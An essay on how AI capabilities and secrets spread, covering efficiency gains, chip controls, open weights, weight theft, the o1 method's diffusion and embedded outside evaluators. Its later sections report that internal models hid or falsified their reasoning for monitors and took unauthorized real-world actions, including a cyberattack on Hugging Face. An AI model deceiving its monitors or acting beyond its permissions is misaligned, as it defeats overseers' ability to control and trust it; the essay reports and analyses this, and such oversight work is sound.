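*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of computing yields, rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ operations after *t* years. Estimates vary widely, and Barnett gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

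| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |

At the sixfold rate, a developer with a thirty-sixth of the leader's computing could match today's model in two years. By then the leader would have a better model, because it benefits from the same methods. If it still used 10²⁶ operations, its new model would be as capable as one that would have taken 36 times as many operations two years earlier.

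The calculation also covers only one successful training run. It omits most of a developer's costs, including failed experiments, data, salaries and the computing needed to serve customers. It assumes that the follower knows the better methods, although leading companies try to keep theirs secret. Past gains may not continue at the same rate.

Two models in Epoch's data provide a rough check. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch's index after training with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many. If better methods reduce the training computation needed sixfold a year, they would have cut it only to a little under half in that time. Distillation and tuning for public benchmarks could each account for some of the difference. The training estimate for GPT-5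 may also be wrong, since Epoch labels it speculative.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4, 2026, that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. He said most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This makes it harder to hold rivals back by limiting the size of their training runs. Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it for the experiments that lead to better methods, so a company short of chips may be able to copy last year's models but struggle to develop better ones.

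### What keeps the leaders ahead

The largest data centers are too expensive for most competitors. Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, several times the inflation-adjusted cost of the entire Manhattan Project, and much of it was for data centers. A follower can match an old model with far less spending, but it needs a great deal of computing to serve millions of customers while running its own experiments.

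The United States also bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but it has changed the rules repeatedly:

- In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales of some slightly older chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).
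- In May it moved to stop exports to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, a possible loophole that, according to the South China Morning Post's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*, the department had created itself a year earlier.
- On November 16 it issued a rule on remote access, because Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries' data centers without importing any. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that data centers abroad must now identify the end users when they serve companies from China and several other countries. Chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, need additional licenses.

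American and Singaporean authorities have also been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The controls have too many gaps to be a test of how well a strict ban would work. They probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat, but they also made distillation more attractive, since it saves computing power.

So far, the leaders have stayed ahead mainly by continuing to improve. By Epoch's measure, American companies made every frontier model from 2023 on, although Chinese developers were never more than 14 months behind. The claim that monopoly fails therefore holds for each level of ability, which others soon reach, but it doesn't imply that the leaders soon change. Oppenheimer similarly thought in 1947 that a country could keep its lead by being better at the work, though he later doubted how much safety a lead would bring.

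### Chips and fissile material

In the 43 works that Hatz reviewed, several researchers propose controlling advanced chips much as governments control fissile material. One proposal, "Chips for Peace", is named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Participating countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and together withhold chips and other essential inputs from countries that did not join.

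Chips are a promising point of control because very few factories can make the best ones, and those factories depend on a few suppliers of memory and of the machines that print circuits. Barnett thinks governments could track new chips fairly easily, and that most existing chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centers.

The comparison between chips and fissile material weakens after the chips leave the factory. Even a well-designed bomb needs kilograms of fissile material, whereas the number of chips needed to match a given model falls every year. A company can also rent chips on another continent and use them over the internet, which is impossible with plutonium. Each new bomb needs more fissile material, while a trained model can be copied at almost no cost. Chips also have far more civilian uses than enriched uranium, so restricting them hurts more people who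 have no interest in dangerous AI.

Hatz adds a political objection. If a group of advanced countries rationed chips, it would divide the world into countries with AI and countries without, and many countries already complain about that kind of division over nuclear weapons. She thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is useful even where it fails, because it is worth knowing that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

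### Barnett's warning to governments

Barnett works at MIRI, the nonprofit that published the study of Szilard's secrecy. In his August 2026 paper, he asks whether governments could still stop advanced AI if they later decided they had to. He starts from a proposed international agreement that would ban training runs above a set amount of computing. Countries would move large clusters of chips into monitored data centers, track new ones, and let rivals verify that they were complying. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, since efficiency gains would soon make the limit much less effective.

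He then lists 15 ways this could become impractical and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse. Two are continued algorithmic progress and new methods that need much less computing. If one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors could not find every card. The other three are developing a catastrophically dangerous model, publishing it, and releasing a model that acts on its own. Once someone has trained such a model, governments have to control every small cluster that could run it. Deleting the model would not reassure a country's rivals, because the country could not prove it had destroyed every copy.

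Since nobody knows when it will be too late, Barnett recommends acting early, which he thinks would require relatively little sacrifice now. That seems optimistic for the research limits, because physicists in 1940 agreed to delay papers on one narrow subject during a war, while general AI research is the main business of some of the world's richest companies. He also lists what he judges could happen, but doesn't estimate when.

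The measured lags make Oppenheimer's warning more urgent, though. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability tomorrow and nothing changed, an open-weight model might have it within a year. A government could still forbid publication at home, but to stop the spread it would need other countries to do the same.

### The case for publishing weights

AISI lists practical benefits of open weights. A hospital or ministry can run a model on its own computers without sending data to the developer. It can also adapt the model and rely on it without fearing that the provider will change or withdraw it. Independent researchers can study the model's internals, which some safety research requires. Publishing the weights also makes it harder for a few companies or governments to decide who may use powerful AI.

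Supporters of open models say they help defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help fight off an attack on its systems. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

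Good evidence supports the critic's worry. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. CAISI found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, the model's predecessor, allowed it to help develop such attacks. Once users have a model's weights, they can often train away its refusals, and the developer can no longer monitor those users or cut off their access.

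AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an unrestricted equivalent. This is a reason to delay publishing the weights of models that are good at hacking, even for people who generally favor openness, because a developer cannot take back weights once they are published. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of frontier models reportedly does not cover open models so far.

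## What AI companies can keep secret, and for how long

A company that keeps a model's weights to itself may also want to hide how it trained the model and what the model can do. The weights are a file, so they get out only if somebody copies them. Training methods spread through published papers and employees who change jobs, and rivals may also work them out for themselves. The company itself often reveals what a model can do, because it wants customers, investors and credit.

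### Weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of an expensive training run for almost nothing. The owner may not notice, because it still has its own copy. Theft will matter more as models do more AI research. Barnett points out that just running a model able to do such research could rapidly improve algorithms, so a thief might gain new methods as well as the model.

The best-known leaks of model weights involved copies that companies had given to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. No leak of GPT-4's weights has become public since OpenAI released the model in March 2023. This is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because a government that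 stole them would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

One of the most detailed public assessments is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND. They described 38 ways to attack a developer and five levels of security. The lowest would stop amateurs, and the highest would stop the most capable governments at full effort. They thought no company could yet reach the highest level, which would take years of work and help from national security agencies. Companies have since improved their defenses. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections meant to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not a government that specifically targeted the company.

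One of these protections limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy a terabyte of weights in less than three hours. At one megabyte a second it would take nearly twelve days, which gives the company more time to notice. The limit works because the weights are a large file, so it does little to protect a training method that fits on one page.

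### Training methods

Researchers can carry a method in their heads. Ord uses the bomb project to estimate how quickly ideas leak from even a very secure organization. He finds that key ideas from the American and British projects reached the Soviet Union roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. A summary of the MAUD Committee's report arrived in September 1941, two months after the committee finished it. Soviet intelligence learned about plutonium in March 1943, about two years after chemists at Berkeley had isolated it.

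Ord applies this to a proposal that developers first make AI more powerful and work out how to control it only just before it reaches general intelligence. He argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, rivals would be close behind, leaving the leader almost no time to spend on safety. Safety research therefore has to proceed alongside the work of making AI more powerful. Ord takes seriously the objection that only the Soviet Union spied this well, and that it had the help of heavy investment and of communists abroad who rarely wanted money. He guesses that spying will still work, and that a belief in open technology might motivate people as communism once did.

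A leak alone does not bring a rival close behind, as the Soviet Union's long wait for plutonium showed. Ord's conclusion is more convincing for AI, because a competitor that already has chips can try a new training method much sooner than a country can build a reactor.

Even a secret government program might be discovered. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit the best AI researchers without anyone noticing, just as Soviet physicists noticed that American names were missing from the journals of 1940.

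### How long o1's method stayed secret

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. The company said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. It also said o1's results kept improving with more of this training and more time to think. But it did not publish the method, and it showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

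DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model that November. On January 20, 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's announcement, it published R1's weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describing how the model was trained. On a set of competition problems for American high school students, R1 scored 79.8 percent and o1 scored 79.2.

In one simple experiment, DeepSeek took a model without special training in reasoning, gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it for correct answers and for setting out its work in the required format. The model's score on the competition problems rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. To make R1, DeepSeek also used written examples of good reasoning and several more rounds of training.

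OpenAI's announcement of o1 proved to competitors that this kind of training could work, just as Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb could be built. Ord calls the fact that the bomb was possible "just a single bit of information" but one of the most important secrets. The explosion revealed nothing about how to make a bomb, whereas OpenAI also named the general technique and said that using more of it helped.

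DeepSeek probably needed OpenAI's example less than this suggests. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it published a paper on mathematical reasoning that described the learning algorithm it later used for R1. Moonshot described a similar approach the same week R1 came out. OpenAI's announcement of o1 may have persuaded both companies to spend more on an idea they were already pursuing. They could also catch up in months because they already had chips and capable models to start from.

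DeepSeek may also have had help from OpenAI's models. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but did not publish it. When *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs. It acknowledged that the model R1 was built on had learned from web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

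Those answers may have improved the starting model, but they do not easily explain why its score then rose 55 points in training that rewarded it for solving problems. OpenAI had also hidden o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it. On the public evidence, DeepSeek probably worked out most of the method itself, but only the two companies have the records that could show how much it took from OpenAI.

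### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had taken 88 hours to prove that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had unpublished work on the subject with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the pair's method after hearing about their work.

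OpenAI denies seeing the work. Buckmaster had used the company's coding tool during the previous two months, but OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model. Even if both statements are true, someone at OpenAI could have heard that a certain approach was promising without seeing any of the mathematics. Such a rumor can help a team decide where to focus its effort.

Timing usually helps distinguish a leak from an independent discovery, but it is little use when agents can finish a proof in four days, because a team that received a hint and a team that thought of the method itself might publish at almost the same time. Similar ideas do not prove copying either, since people can reach the same idea independently, as physicists did with the chain reaction in 1939.

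According to the mathematician Terence Tao, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof in November that the equations can produce infinite speeds without any outside force. The proof shows how much they knew about the problem, but not where OpenAI got its method. The best evidence of that would be dated records of why OpenAI chose its approach and what it told its agents, and OpenAI controls those records.

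### Models that companies hold back

A company can reveal what a model can do without releasing it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Competitors now know that such a model exists, although they can't test it.

In August 2026 Anthropic described another unreleased model, "Model 2", in a risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company used the model heavily for programming, for tasks it carried out on its own, and for generating data. Model 2 was noticeably better than Anthropic's released models at many internal tasks. Anthropic said it routinely trained exploratory versions that it did not intend to release. A company can therefore benefit from a model for months while the public judges its progress by weaker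 ones.

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to use future frontier models only internally, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

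Outsiders cannot check most of this, since the sources are anonymous and the models are secret. It does fit what Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said openly, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). People who stay at the companies may be more hopeful than those who leave or talk to reporters, so neither account shows how common these fears are.

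Keeping a model inside the company also does not protect the public from the model. During internal tests, models at both OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorized actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

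Evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

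Anthropic now gives some outsiders access to its work during development. In October 2026, six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began working in its offices with company equipment and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what METR publishes, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that it can require redactions.

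METR had already reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report under weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed that review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal version of the report. When METR later got much deeper access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The right to publish is therefore a poor measure of openness on its own, because the more secrets evaluators see, the more the company may want to remove.

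METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. The American government had a similar problem in 1945. According to Ord, the first release of the Smyth Report included a sentence about reactor poisoning, the buildup of substances that absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor. Officials cut the sentence from the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the omission that reactor poisoning was important.

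Inside access has already corrected one public impression. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which put the central estimate just below two but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

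In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed.
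- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating to earn a reward, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these agreements but argues that they break Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give evaluators the same access as an employee, because these groups see only what OpenAI has agreed to show them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction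 protects OpenAI from rumors, but it lets the company block a true statement that Apollo can't prove any other way.

Apollo is at least allowed to tell readers about such limits, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the narrowed scope might keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding. If so, readers will know that an important question is still open, which is better than false reassurance but doesn't help them much in judging the models.

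Companies have practical reasons to be careful with evaluators. Each one is another place secrets can leak from. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. There are also no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

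### What secrecy achieves

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to avoid speeding up other developers. The redactions could make AI safer by slowing a race, but they also protect Anthropic's business, and readers who cannot see the evidence cannot tell which reason mattered more.

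Secrecy is easiest to defend when it keeps dangerous abilities from criminals. Most criminals could never train a frontier model, so they depend on what companies release or fail to protect. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later it planned a broad release but limited the most powerful hacking features to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such limits give defenders some time but cannot keep these abilities from criminals permanently, because open-weight models catch up within months.

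Using secrecy to gain time for safety work is less reliable, because the company has to stay ahead and choose to use its lead for safety. Companies do sometimes make that choice. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. But Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior." If he is right, a lead of a few months is probably too short to solve the safety problem.

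A company could keep its training methods secret and still publish evidence of how its models misbehave, much as Oppenheimer in 1953 wanted candor about the arms race but not about weapon designs. The distinction is harder to apply to AI that speeds up AI research. The public needs to know how fast this is happening to judge the danger, but competitors may also learn from the evidence how to do it.
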